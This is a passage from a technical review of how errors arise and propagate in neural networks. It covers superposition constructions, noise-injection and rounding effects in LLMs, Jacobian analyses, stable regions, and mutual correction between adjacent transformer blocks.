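The next layer receives these slightly wrong results as its input. A Boolean value can only be 0 or 1, however, so the network can round it. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1.5).$$

This function is 0 for inputs below 0.25 and 1 for inputs above 0.75, with a straight line in between. If the correct value is 0, an error of 0.2 disappears at once, and an error of 0.3 falls to 0.1 and disappears in the next layer. But an error of 0.6 grows to 0.7, then to 0.9, and then to 1, which is the wrong value.

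A network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own pair of rounding neurons, so the correction must also run in superposition, which adds more interference. Hänni and colleagues construct layers that correct errors despite this interference. With these layers, a deep network of width $D$ can emulate Boolean circuits of width about $D^{1.5}$, up to logarithmic factors, and of any depth polynomial in the width. For example, a network of width 10,000 could emulate a circuit about a million gates wide if we ignore the logarithmic factors, but these may remove much of the advantage.

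The circuit must be sparse throughout, with at most $s$ values equal to 1 in the input and after every layer. A sparse input does not guarantee this. For example, ten active features make 45 pairwise ANDs true, and computing the pairwise ANDs of those would make many more true.

*On the complexity of neural computation in superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses thresholding to restore exact Boolean values between layers. A threshold unit outputs exactly 0 or 1. If the interference at its input is smaller than its margin, it gives the same output as in an ideal circuit and passes no error to the next layer.

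*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a width requirement. In its circuits, each unit writes its output into a shared stream along its own random direction. Let $K$ be the largest number of active directions in the stream at any time and $Q$ the total number of gates that read from it. For AND gates with two inputs and a threshold of 1.5, a width slightly above $16\,K\ln Q$ is enough in large systems. The proof adds up each gate's probability of misreading an error-free stream. If no gate would misread it, the real stream matches the error-free one at every layer.

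Depth therefore has little direct effect on the required width, since going from a million reads to a billion raises it by only 50%. Depth can still raise the required width a lot by increasing $K$, which includes every active output written so far unless the network erases those it no longer needs.

Both methods need a list of allowed values. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, the network has nothing to round it to.

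### Embedding whole circuits

A more general construction, which doesn't require Boolean values, places $T$ small networks, called circuits, inside one large network. Each circuit has $d$ neurons per layer and the large network has $D$, with $Td$ greater than $D$, so the circuits must share neurons. At most $z$ circuits are active on any input. All the networks are ReLU networks without a residual stream.

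The construction copies each circuit neuron to $S$ neurons of the large network and reads it back by averaging over these copies. Neurons of the same circuit never share a large neuron, because they tend to be active together. Neurons from two different circuits share at most one. In every layer the construction reshuffles the assignment, so that a circuit does not keep the same neighbours. The weight matrix of the large network is then

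$$W_\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t^{\ell}\, w_t^{\ell}\, U_t^{\ell-1},$$

where $w_t^{\ell}$ contains the circuit's own weights, $U_t^{\ell-1}$ averages over its copies in the previous layer and $E_t^{\ell}$ writes the result to its copies in the next one. The sum runs over all $T$ circuits. An inactive circuit has no activity, but its weights are still in the matrix.

The error calculation works only if $z$ is much smaller than $D/d$. The neurons of an inactive circuit must also all be zero, and stay at zero when a little noise reaches them. An active circuit may pass on its own noise but must not amplify it relative to the signal. The weights of different circuits must be uncorrelated, so that their contributions to the error have unrelated signs.

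### The three error terms

The overlap error comes from active circuits that leak into others through shared neurons. Two circuits chosen at random share a given neuron position with probability $S^2d/D$. If they do, a fraction $1/S$ of one signal appears in the other, so the average leaked energy is

$$\frac{S^2 d}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{S^2} = \frac dD$$

of the signal's energy. With $z$ active circuits, the typical overlap error is $\sqrt{zd/D}$ in an inactive circuit and $\sqrt{(z-1)d/D}$ in an active one, which does not leak into itself. More copies per neuron don't change the average, but they make the worst case milder. A circuit that shares neurons with all $z$ active circuits has an overlap error of up to $z/S$.

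Propagation error results from a layer processing the errors in the previous layer's output. It is the largest of the three errors, but it appears only from layer 2 onward. The designer can embed the inputs so that the first multiplication is exact, which leaves layer 1 with only overlap error.

In layer 2, the noise that leaked into the inactive circuits passes through their weights, and the shared neurons carry part of it back into the active circuits. There are $T$ circuits that can return noise in this way, so the return trip multiplies the noise by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$. Together with the original leak this gives

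$$\sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Td}{D}} = \frac dD\sqrt{zT}.$$

A toy model with a single computational layer therefore leaves out the main source of error. In very preliminary experiments, trained one-layer networks spread each circuit over many neurons, but used only a few neurons per circuit when their inputs contained noise, as a later layer's inputs would.

The third term is the activation error, which occurs when interference changes whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, compared with running its circuit alone. This error is never larger than the interference that caused it. The estimates for the other two terms already cover it, because they assume the affected neurons let all noise through.

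If every neuron let noise through, each layer would multiply the error by $\sqrt{Td/D}$, which is above 1 whenever the circuits have to share neurons. The flat part of the ReLU prevents this. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays at zero and blocks small noise, so noise reaches the next layer only through the neurons of active circuits. The noise in inactive circuits then starts afresh in each layer. Active circuits receive one new, roughly independent contribution per layer, and the energies of these contributions add up:

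$$\text{typical error after layer } \ell \approx \frac dD\sqrt{(\ell-1)\,zT}, \qquad \ell\ge 2.$$

An earlier version of the construction handled error propagation through several layers incorrectly. Its way of embedding the circuits makes errors grow much too fast in a deep network. The corrected version limits the errors by restricting each circuit to a small share of the neurons.

### A worked example

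For example, a network with $D = 1000$ neurons per layer and $T = 2000$ circuits of width $d = 4$ has to fit 8,000 circuit neurons into 1,000 real ones. Three of the circuits are active ($z = 3$). The figures below are relative to the signal and omit constant factors.

After layer 1, the overlap error is about 0.09 in active circuits and 0.11 in inactive ones. The return trip multiplies the error from inactive circuits by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, so the typical error in an active circuit is 0.31 after layer 2. It then grows like the square root of depth and reaches 0.69 after layer 6. Without the blocking neurons, it would be 0.88 after layer 3 and would exceed the signal after layer 4, at 2.5.

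There are 1.3 billion ways to choose the three active circuits, and some of them are unlucky. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, the largest error over all these inputs is about

$$\frac{zd}{D}\sqrt{T\ln T} = 0.012\times\sqrt{2000\times7.6} \approx 1.5.$$

The estimate omits another factor of $\sqrt2$ that comes from taking the maximum of Gaussian variables. Such a network would probably be usable on a typical input at shallow depth, but on some inputs the noise in at least one circuit would exceed the signal.

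### A test with rotating vectors

One such network, with weights set by hand, had 1,000 neurons per layer, 557 circuits of width 4 and 6 copies of each circuit neuron. Each circuit received a two-dimensional vector of length 1 and rotated it by a fixed, randomly chosen angle in each of five layers.

Some of the assumptions were hard to satisfy. A plain rotation passes small noise on unchanged, so the designers gave each circuit an on-indicator, a Boolean value that allows the rotation only if it is 1. Each layer cleans the indicator with the rounding function $f$. Because all the circuits handle the indicator in the same way, their weights were also correlated. Interference from many circuits would then add up in one direction, much as a small nonzero mean in the matrix can make approximate message passing diverge. The designers therefore embedded the shared part of the weights separately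 and balanced it so that its interference between different circuits averages to zero.

For an active circuit, the adapted theory predicts a mean squared error after rotation $\ell$ of

$$(\ell-1)\,T c^2\,(9z-8) + 9\,\ell\, c\,(z-1), \qquad c = \frac dD - \frac{1}{ST}.$$

In this network, $c$ is 0.0037. The table compares the formula's predictions with the test results. Always guessing the average vector, which is zero, would give a squared error of 1.

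| Rotation | Predicted, 1 active circuit | Measured | Predicted, 3 active circuits | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | below 1 | 0.07 | below 1 |
| 2 | 0.008 | below 1 | 0.28 | below 1 |
| 3 | 0.015 | below 1 | 0.49 | below 1 |
| 4 | 0.023 | below 1 | 0.70 | 1 or more |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1 or more | 0.91 | 1 or more |

The prediction was good for the first rotation with one active circuit, but it underestimated the error by steadily more as depth and the number of active circuits increased. After five rotations with one active circuit, the measured error was more than 30 times the predicted error. In the theory, squared errors grow in proportion to depth, but the measured ones grew faster.

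In the worst case, all 557 circuits beat the trivial guess for two rotations when one circuit was active, but for only one rotation when two were active. When three were active, at least one circuit failed to beat it on some input in the first rotation.

The theory breaks down because it assumes that noise never opens a neuron that should stay closed. The rounding function tolerates errors of up to 0.25 in the on-indicator. A single shared neuron contributes 1/6, or 0.17, so an inactive circuit can tolerate one active neighbour. Two active neighbours can raise the indicator to 0.33, which exceeds that tolerance. With three active circuits, more than 20 inactive circuits should have two active neighbours by chance. Their neurons open and let more noise through, which opens further neurons in a runaway process that the designers call a seizure.

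The theory worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below about 0.004. At $D = 1000$ and $d = 4$, this limit allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing any neurons. If the limit also holds at $D = 10{,}000$, it allows 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing. The asymptotic result may therefore be right, even though small networks can hardly benefit from it.

A network could avoid most seizures by storing the on-indicators at the start and copying them from layer to layer. That works for this task because the set of active circuits never changes. In a realistic network, which circuits run later probably depends on earlier results.

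### Tiny error rates and frequent failures

The rotation test had to distinguish the average circuit from the worst one. Li and colleagues show how much average and worst-case measures can differ, even in a single layer. Their network stores $m$ features along random Gaussian directions, and a random set of $k$ features is active. For each pair of features, one threshold unit outputs the pair's AND.

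The simulation used 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, in a layer of width 273,387. On average, a fraction of $7\times10^{-22}$ of the outputs was wrong. Yet at least one output was wrong in 85% of the simulated cases, each of which used new directions and a new active set.

There are $6\times10^{23}$ pairs, and in nearly all of them neither feature is active. The correct reading for such a pair is 0, and interference would have to push it past a threshold of 1.62, about 19 standard deviations away, so these pairs practically never fail. When one feature is active, the correct reading is 1, and a push of only about 7 standard deviations would cross the threshold. There are $10^{15}$ of these pairs, enough for several hundred errors per case on average. Because the error rate is an average over all pairs, it mainly reflects the reliability of pairs with no active feature.

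The two measures also require different widths. The average error rate goes to zero as long as the width grows faster than $k$, no matter how many features the layer stores. For all outputs to be correct on a typical input, the width must be at least about $2k\ln m$ when $m$ is vastly larger than $k$.

The expected number of errors can mislead in the other direction. In another simulation, with far more features still, all 4,096 cases were free of errors although the expected number of wrong outputs was $2.8\times10^{19}$, because pairs share features. An unusually high reading of one active feature can push its pairs with a huge number of inactive features over the threshold together. This is so rare that thousands of trials may not include it, but it dominates the expected value.

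A layer that is correct on nearly all random inputs may still be easy to break on purpose. Someone who knows the feature directions can choose active features whose directions all have a positive dot product with the direction that one pair's unit reads. Their contributions then have the same sign and add up in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$. For a fixed threshold of 1.5, Li and colleagues prove that being correct on every input requires a width of order $k^2\ln m$, compared with $k\ln m$ for random inputs.

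An attacker who can alter the hidden state directly needs an even smaller change. With 1,024 active features, the hidden state has a length of about 32, but a change of length around 1 in the right direction is enough to flip an output. Random interference of the same length would almost certainly do no harm, because it would be spread over all directions.

### Interference frozen into trained weights

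In hand-built networks, the designer imposes the irregular pattern of shared neurons, but preliminary experiments suggest that training can also produce such a pattern. The network in these experiments was trained to remove a little Gaussian noise from sparse vectors, which had two or three entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. It had 3,072 inputs but only 1,024 hidden neurons, so it had to use superposition. The training data was effectively unlimited, so chance features of a small dataset cannot explain the pattern.

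In a comparison network with more hidden neurons than inputs, the trained weights took only five different values, apart from small numerical errors. In the network with superposition, the weights into the hidden layer still clustered near 0, 1.5 and −1.5, but were scattered irregularly within each cluster.

The likely cause is what physicists call frustration. If three magnets sit in a triangle and each tends to point opposite to its neighbours, two can do so, but the third cannot be opposite to both. Likewise, the 3,072 features would ideally all have orthogonal directions, but 1,024 dimensions allow only 1,024 of them. No regular arrangement satisfies all these constraints, so training settles on one of very many irregular ones that are about equally good. A simplified mean-field model treats the choice between the three clusters as random. Some features then overlap more than others by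 chance, which moves each weight slightly away from the centre of its cluster.

The scatter stays fixed once training ends. Two features interfere in the same way every time they are active together, so averaging over more inputs does not remove the interference.

The model agrees only partly with the experiments. It predicts Gaussian scatter, which roughly describes the central cluster, but the outer clusters have additional structure. The experiments also used an unusual activation function and loss, chosen to keep the theory simple. With more common choices, the weights of different neurons were coupled and the simple model no longer applied. Because the network had only one hidden layer, the experiments provide no evidence about how frozen interference grows with depth. They do make it somewhat more plausible that trained networks share neurons irregularly, as the hand-built ones do.

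### What happens when more circuits are active

All the error formulas get worse as the number of active circuits $z$ grows, but at different speeds. In the circuits construction, the typical error grows like $\sqrt z$ and the worst-case estimate like $z$. If the worst-case estimate has to stay below the signal, the number of circuits is limited by

$$T\ln T < \left(\frac{D}{zd}\right)^2.$$

For $D = 1000$ and $d = 4$, ignoring constants, this allows around 7,000 circuits if one is active at a time and around 1,000 if three are. With seven active, the limit falls to about 230. Superposition then has no advantage, because the network could hold 250 circuits by giving each its own neurons.

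The formulas stop applying when too many circuits are active. With 6 copies per circuit neuron, each active circuit opens 24 of the layer's 1,000 neurons, so three active circuits open about 7% of the layer and 40 open more than 60%. With 40 active, noise can pass from one inactive circuit to another nearly everywhere, and the error again grows by a factor close to $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, so it grows exponentially with depth instead of as the square root of depth.

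A trained network can have a high share of active neurons without having reached this point. In GPT-2, about 20% of the feed-forward neurons are active at a time, more than the construction would suggest. But two neurons can also block noise while both are active, as in the rounding function for inputs above 0.75. Blocking noise depends more on a flat response than on zero output, and some trained models do respond very little to small disturbances around their usual hidden states.

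Li and colleagues prove that if a layer also carries unrelated active content, the required width grows in proportion to the total activity. If the features that a set of units reads make up only a quarter of what is active, the layer needs to be four times as wide. A residual stream carries the output of every earlier block, so sparsity within one group of features is not enough. The overall sparsity of trained representations has to be measured.

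The assumption of uncorrelated circuits may fail in trained networks because it can be useful for related circuits to share neurons. For example, a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France can use some of the same neurons for both facts, since both lead to the answer "Paris". This sharing saves space and does no harm as long as the answers agree. When the answers differ, errors from related circuits tend to point the same way, making the total error larger than the formulas predict.

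## Disturbances injected into trained networks

Nobody can list what each weight of a trained network is for, so its errors can't be accounted for exactly, as they can in a hand-built network. Researchers instead run injection experiments, in which they add a chosen vector $\delta$ to the hidden state after one block and track the resulting error through the later blocks. Apart from rounding, those blocks introduce no errors of their own.

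### The linear prediction

If $\delta$ is small enough, each block acts on it through its Jacobian, and the error after the last block is

$$\Delta h_L \approx J_L J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\,\delta = P\,\delta.$$

This prediction is linear, so doubling the disturbance should double the error at every later block. Repeating the injection at several sizes would test this.

The growth also depends on the error's direction, because $P$ stretches $d$ orthogonal input directions by the factors $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_d$, its singular values. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over these directions, so on average

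$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P\delta\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2.$$

Suppose $d$ is 4,096, one singular value is 64 and all the others are zero. Random noise then keeps its energy on average, so a test with random noise would not reveal that a disturbance along the direction with the nonzero singular value grows 64-fold in length.

### Amplification and absorption

Jing and colleagues studied seven language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Vicuna, OPT, Mistral and Qwen families. They mainly injected Gaussian noise with a norm 1% that of the hidden states, chosen to match the errors that pruning causes. In LLaMA-2-7B, the relative error grew when the noise was injected into an early block, but usually shrank steadily when it was injected into a middle or late block, which they call absorption. Blocks only a few positions apart could differ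 substantially, so depth alone does not predict the outcome. The other models showed the same overall pattern, with different strengths.

The noise level is defined over a whole batch of tokens, so a few tokens with huge hidden states raise the relative noise on the rest. If one of 2,048 tokens has a hidden state of length 1,000 and the rest have length 5, a noise level of 1% overall means 4.5% on the ordinary tokens.

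The relative error can also fall without the network removing any of the error. If the hidden state doubles in length while the error stays the same, the relative error halves. The angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states shrinks too. Jing and colleagues cite the cosine of this angle as evidence that the network actively turns the state back, but the cosine can't distinguish removal from dilution. The absolute length of the error would show whether the network had removed any of it.

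Jing and colleagues used their measurements to adjust how many weights pruning methods remove from each block, shifting some of the removals towards blocks whose errors are absorbed later in the network. With 70% of the weights removed, this lowered perplexity by 7.13% on average. On LLaMA-2-7B, with one common pruning method, perplexity fell from 30.55 to 23.19, while random shifts of the same kind raised it to 36.72. The measurements therefore contain information about the blocks. But a competing rule, derived from a linear theory in which errors only accumulate, reached a lower perplexity of 22.00 on the same model, so the pruning results don't show that the linear theory is wrong.

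### The smaller probe and 16-bit rounding

When Jing and colleagues reduced the noise from 1% to 0.01%, the relative error in LLaMA-2-7B grew with depth from all three injection points they plotted (layers 1, 12 and 24), including those where the network had absorbed the 1% noise. Dilution can't explain this difference, since the hidden state grows equally in both cases. Jing and colleagues conclude that small errors follow the Jacobians and accumulate, while the nonlinear parts of the network (normalization, softmax and activation functions) respond to larger errors by pulling the hidden state back towards its usual values.

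But they used FP16 arithmetic, where rounding alone can change a value by 0.05%, five times the size of the smaller, 0.01% probe. In BF16, rounding can change a value by 0.4%, which is close even to the size of the 1% probe. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) bounds the effect of rounding a function's input by $L\epsilon\lVert x\rVert$, where $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant and $\epsilon$ is the unit round-off. The corresponding bound for the 0.01% probe is a fifth as large.

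Rounding can amplify such small differences. Two values that differ by a tenth of the gap between neighbouring FP16 numbers will round to the same number nine times out of ten and end up a full gap apart once in ten. The average squared difference therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.1 squared gaps. Every block rounds again, so two runs that start almost identical can drift apart whichever layer the disturbance is injected at.

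Jing and colleagues argue that the transition from amplification to absorption is continuous and that this rules out a numerical artifact. It does not. Suppose that the later blocks halve every injected error, whatever its size, and that rounding adds an independent relative error of 0.05% by the end. The energies add:

| Injected | Final error without rounding | Final error with rounding | Final error divided by injected error |
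|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.502% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.071% | 0.71 |
| 0.03% | 0.015% | 0.052% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.050% | 5.0 |

The result changes smoothly from absorption to amplification although the network responds identically at every size.

Other measurements also point to rounding. Jaca and colleagues disturbed the starting state of a single token by varying amounts. The error grew in the first layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. In the level part, its size was proportional to the initial disturbance raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which is consistent with a linear relationship. For disturbances below a certain size, the error stayed at about 0.0005, the spacing of FP16 numbers between 0.5 and 1. This doesn't test absorption in the middle layers directly, because the disturbance entered at the start.

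Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, describe three ranges of disturbance size. The smallest disturbances vanish and leave the output constant. Somewhat larger ones trigger rounding errors that dominate the result, and for still larger ones the real difference between inputs outweighs those errors. The researchers also found that in early layers a minor disturbance either grows rapidly or disappears, as one would expect if values round either to the same number or to different ones.

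The 0.01% result is therefore weak evidence for a reversal in the network's own response. Repeating the two injections in FP32, where the rounding unit is about 1,700 times smaller than the probe, would largely settle the question. The absorption at 1% doesn't have this problem, because a disturbance of that size is well above the FP16 floor.

### Jacobians of trained models

One can also calculate the linear response directly. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the full Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B in FP32, using the last token of each of 1,000 text samples. For OLMo, they also included the untrained network and an intermediate checkpoint to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

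They report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation in a plane combined with stretching or shrinking. A random Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows has a similar share. On average, only about 51 of its eigenvalues are real, so almost 99% are complex.

In the first five blocks of Llama, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is around a million, and there is little overlap between the input directions a block stretches most and the output directions it writes to. In layers 5 to 19 the ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000, and only 17–30% of the eigenvalues have a magnitude above 1. In the last twelve blocks the ratio rises again, but the input and output directions overlap more and more. This overlap, which would be 1 for a symmetric matrix and 0.016 by chance, rises from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29.

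The overlap in late blocks comes largely from the residual connection, which the Jacobian includes. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted it, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every block, so the overlap in the full Jacobian doesn't show that late blocks compute something symmetric. Late blocks mostly pass an error through unchanged and add a comparatively small response.

Eigenvalues alone can't predict how much an error grows, because the stretching can come from one direction feeding into another. For example,

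$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 10\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 0.5, but it turns the vector $(0,1)$ into $(10,\,0.5)$. Matrices like this, whose eigenvectors are not orthogonal, are called non-normal. Repeated application eventually shrinks every vector, but a network has a limited number of blocks.

### A bottleneck for disturbances

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians together and measured how many directions dominate the product. Their measure, the effective rank, is

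$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

It equals $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama, it is about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 blocks. It falls to 5.9 across Gemma's 42 blocks. In OLMo, it is about 326 before training and 42 after. The untrained value may be too low because the calculation kept only 512 directions.

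If seven directions carried all the gain equally, a disturbance entirely within them would end up about 24 times as long as random noise of the same initial length. Random noise from an early block would also end up with nearly all of its energy in the same seven output directions.

Effective rank compares the singular values only with each other, so a low effective rank does not show that errors disappear. A matrix that stretches seven directions 316-fold and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of 7.5, yet it removes no error. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore go too far when they write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end.

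The bottleneck depends on the trained non-normal structure. Removing the non-normal part of every Llama Jacobian while keeping the eigenvalues raised the effective rank of the product from about 7 to 45. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of equal total energy raised the effective rank to 216. Random-network theory would not have predicted the bottleneck from the average size of the weights.

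Another result supports the random-network picture. The strongest output directions of one Llama block overlap with the strongest input directions of the next no more than expected by chance. This helps explain why worst-case bounds, which assume perfect alignment, are so loose. In trained OLMo, the overlap was twice the chance level but still very small.

These Jacobians leave out the interactions between tokens that occur in ordinary text. Each block received a single token with no context, so attention always gave that token a weight of 1. An error could neither arrive from another token nor change the attention weights, although the second effect is what makes the worst-case bound for attention so large. The product also uses Jacobians averaged over the samples. If a block turns an error one way on half the inputs and the opposite way on the other half, the turns cancel in the average.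 The calculation is therefore a useful description of typical blocks, but it cannot yet predict how an error will propagate in a given text.

### Stable regions

A Jacobian describes the response at one point. To see how far that description reaches, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a hidden state all the way from one real value to another. They took the last-token states $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first block and ran the rest of the network from

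$$A+\alpha(B-A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At each value they measured how far the final hidden state had moved from its original position.

For two prompts with different endings, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first as $\alpha$ increased, then jumped, then barely changed again. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues infer that the space of hidden states is divided by sharp boundaries into stable regions, where small changes have little effect on the output. The difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, possibly because they distinguish even similar prompts more precisely.

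The main test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. In untrained OLMo models the curve was close to a straight line. It sharpened during training, and the 1-billion-parameter model levelled off earlier than the 7-billion one. Injecting after the seventh block of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

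Hand-built networks need this behaviour to stop interference from spreading, and a workshop version of the study, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), suggests that the regions may contribute to error correction. The experiments don't establish that, because "flat" here means flat compared with the whole distance between two outputs, which may be large. If the final states of two prompts are 50 times as far apart as $A$ and $B$ were, a slope of a tenth of the average still makes an error 5 times as long.

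The curves rule out using one linear gain for every disturbance size. If the output covers 2% of its total distance in the first 30% of the path, extending that slope to the end predicts 7% instead of 100%. Small disturbances here have disproportionately little effect compared with large ones, the opposite of what Jing and colleagues describe. Both findings could be right, because random noise of 1% rarely points towards the hidden state of another prompt. Nobody has yet traced both kinds of disturbance through the same model at matched sizes.

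We also can't tell from changes in individual neurons when linearity ends. Along a path across one stable-region boundary, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last feed-forward block of Qwen2-0.5B switched sign. The output stayed nearly constant over most of that path, which suggests that many small nonlinear changes can together have little effect on the output.

### Blocks that oppose the previous block

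A trained network often still works even after a whole block is removed. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy. Deleting a block injects a disturbance equal to the block's own update with the sign reversed.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a mechanism that may help. They compared the updates of different blocks over about 100,000 tokens. Updates of adjacent blocks tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, although one would expect an update to add something new or reinforce what is there. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the blocks, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Updates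 of blocks further apart were mostly orthogonal or pointed the same way.

A cosine of −0.2 is far from chance. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Real updates occupy fewer dimensions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent blocks on different tokens. The standard deviation there was 0.033, which still puts −0.1 about three standard deviations from the mean. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened.

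Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a block reacts to the previous one by adding $\alpha a$ to its input, where $a$ is the previous block's update. Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles that update in the input, and $\alpha = -1$ removes it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the block's opposition to the previous update strengthened roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, but began to weaken when $\alpha$ exceeded 2. At $\alpha = -1$ the block often wrote in the direction of the missing update, which would partly replace it, though the researchers caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never normally occur.

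They then looked for the directions that a block corrects. Let $R$ be the Jacobian of the block's update, without the residual connection. The block's response to a small disturbance $\delta$ opposes it if $\langle\delta, R\delta\rangle$ is negative, and this inner product depends only on the symmetric part $\tfrac12(R+R^{\top})$. About 3,000 of that matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Many of the directions most prominent in the previous update had eigenvalues near −1, and a smaller group had eigenvalues near 0.5. For pairs of blocks without the pattern, the eigenvalue distribution had a single peak at zero.

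Patrawala and colleagues propose that a block writes several candidate features and the next block, with more context from attention, deletes the wrong ones. While processing "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one block might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete all but "million". They did not test this hypothesis. The correction is selective, and it persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize differently. This is evidence against an alternative explanation, that blocks write too much because normalization removes the length of the residual stream from their input, and later blocks remove some of the excess.

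### Correcting an update and correcting an error

Whether a block corrects an inherited error depends on how the error changes the block's update, $\Delta u_\ell$, and on the angle between that change and the error. A negative cosine between two blocks' updates is not enough to show correction. For example, a block that always writes the same vector can oppose the average update of the block before it, which makes the cosine negative, but an error passes straight through because the block's update never changes.

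The scaling experiment does measure such a change, and it shows that a block counteracts the previous update when that update is too strong. The error in this experiment points exactly along the previous update, whereas rounding and pruning produce errors in many other directions, which the experiment doesn't cover.

Opposition also isn't enough to make an error smaller. For a small error, the response $R\delta$ is the update error in the recurrence for residual networks, which becomes

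$$\lVert\delta+R\delta\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+2\langle\delta,R\delta\rangle+\lVert R\delta\rVert^2.$$

An eigenvalue of −1 of the symmetric part determines only the middle term. Suppose $\delta$ has length 1 and the response is $-\delta$ plus a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The response cancels the original error but adds a new one three times as long. This couldn't happen if $R$ were symmetric, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that $R$ is strongly non-normal in every block. Patrawala and colleagues describe −1 as a full reversal, which is therefore right only for the part of the error along its original direction.

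The distinction matters in *Echo* (2026), a method for sending 4-bit data between the chips that run a language model. *Echo* proves that the relative energy of the final error stays bounded at any depth, provided that the network doesn't amplify noise too much. Without such an assumption, no bound of this kind exists. The paper gives two reasons for the assumption. One is that consecutive blocks cancel each other's contributions, which is suggestive but doesn't establish how they treat noise. Chen and colleagues' measurements of counteraction in quantized models are more direct evidence, because they compare errors with errors.

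### How far a linear gain reaches

The linear approximation can be quite accurate within one block. Patrawala and colleagues compared it with the block's real response to $\alpha a$ for 46 Jacobians and found that the two differed by about 5% when $\alpha$ was between −0.1 and 0.1. If an update is a tenth as long as the hidden state, that range covers disturbances of up to 1% of the hidden state. Nonlinear effects are therefore a little less likely to have dominated the response to the 1% noise that Jing and colleagues used. However, their noise had random directions, and they followed the error through many blocks, where deviations of 5% can accumulate.

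A linear gain is therefore a reasonable approximation for errors that are clearly above the rounding floor and stay well inside a stable region. The floor depends on the number format, and the distance to the region's boundary depends on the prompt and the direction of the error, so neither limit is a fixed percentage.

Even when the response is linear, predictions of error growth can fail if they ignore the error's direction. Take a block with 100 dimensions that multiplies one direction by 10 and all others by 0.5. Random noise gains about 25% in energy, so multiplying the gains of two such blocks predicts an increase by a factor of 1.56. But after the first block, 80% of the error's energy lies in the stretched direction. The prediction is about right if the second block stretches an unrelated direction, but if it stretches the same one, the total increase is 100-fold.

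The chance-level overlap between neighbouring Llama blocks suggests that the second case is more typical for any one pair. Over the whole depth, however, the low effective rank shows that errors concentrate in a few directions. Measuring the gain with fresh random noise at each block would miss this. Jing and colleagues' ratio of final to injected error avoids the problem for the noise they inject, because that noise passes through all later blocks, but not for a pruned or quantized model, where every block receives errors that earlier blocks have already shaped.

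## Errors measured in quantized language models

Quantized models contain the errors that injection experiments leave out. They are also a good natural test because subtracting the original weights from the rounded ones gives the exact error in each matrix. The weight error is the same on every input, and the original model provides the correct hidden states for comparison. Working out how the weight errors combine into a final error is the difficult part.

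In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues tracked the energy of the error from block to block and found that they could mostly ignore the interaction between errors. In September, Chen and colleagues reported that in one model, an interaction cancels more than half of the error that the blocks add. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies define interaction differently.

### The recursion for gains and source errors

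To see how much of the error gains and source errors explain on their own, Zhou and colleagues drop the term for interactions and overlaps, $D_\ell$, from their recursion. That leaves only the gain $G_\ell$ and the source ratio $Q_\ell$:

$$\hat N_\ell = G_\ell\,\hat N_{\ell-1} + Q_\ell, \qquad \hat N_0 = 0.$$

The recursion starts at zero because both models begin with the same token vectors. Take 64 blocks, each with a source ratio of 0.001, which is a relative error of about 0.03. The final error then depends heavily on the gain:

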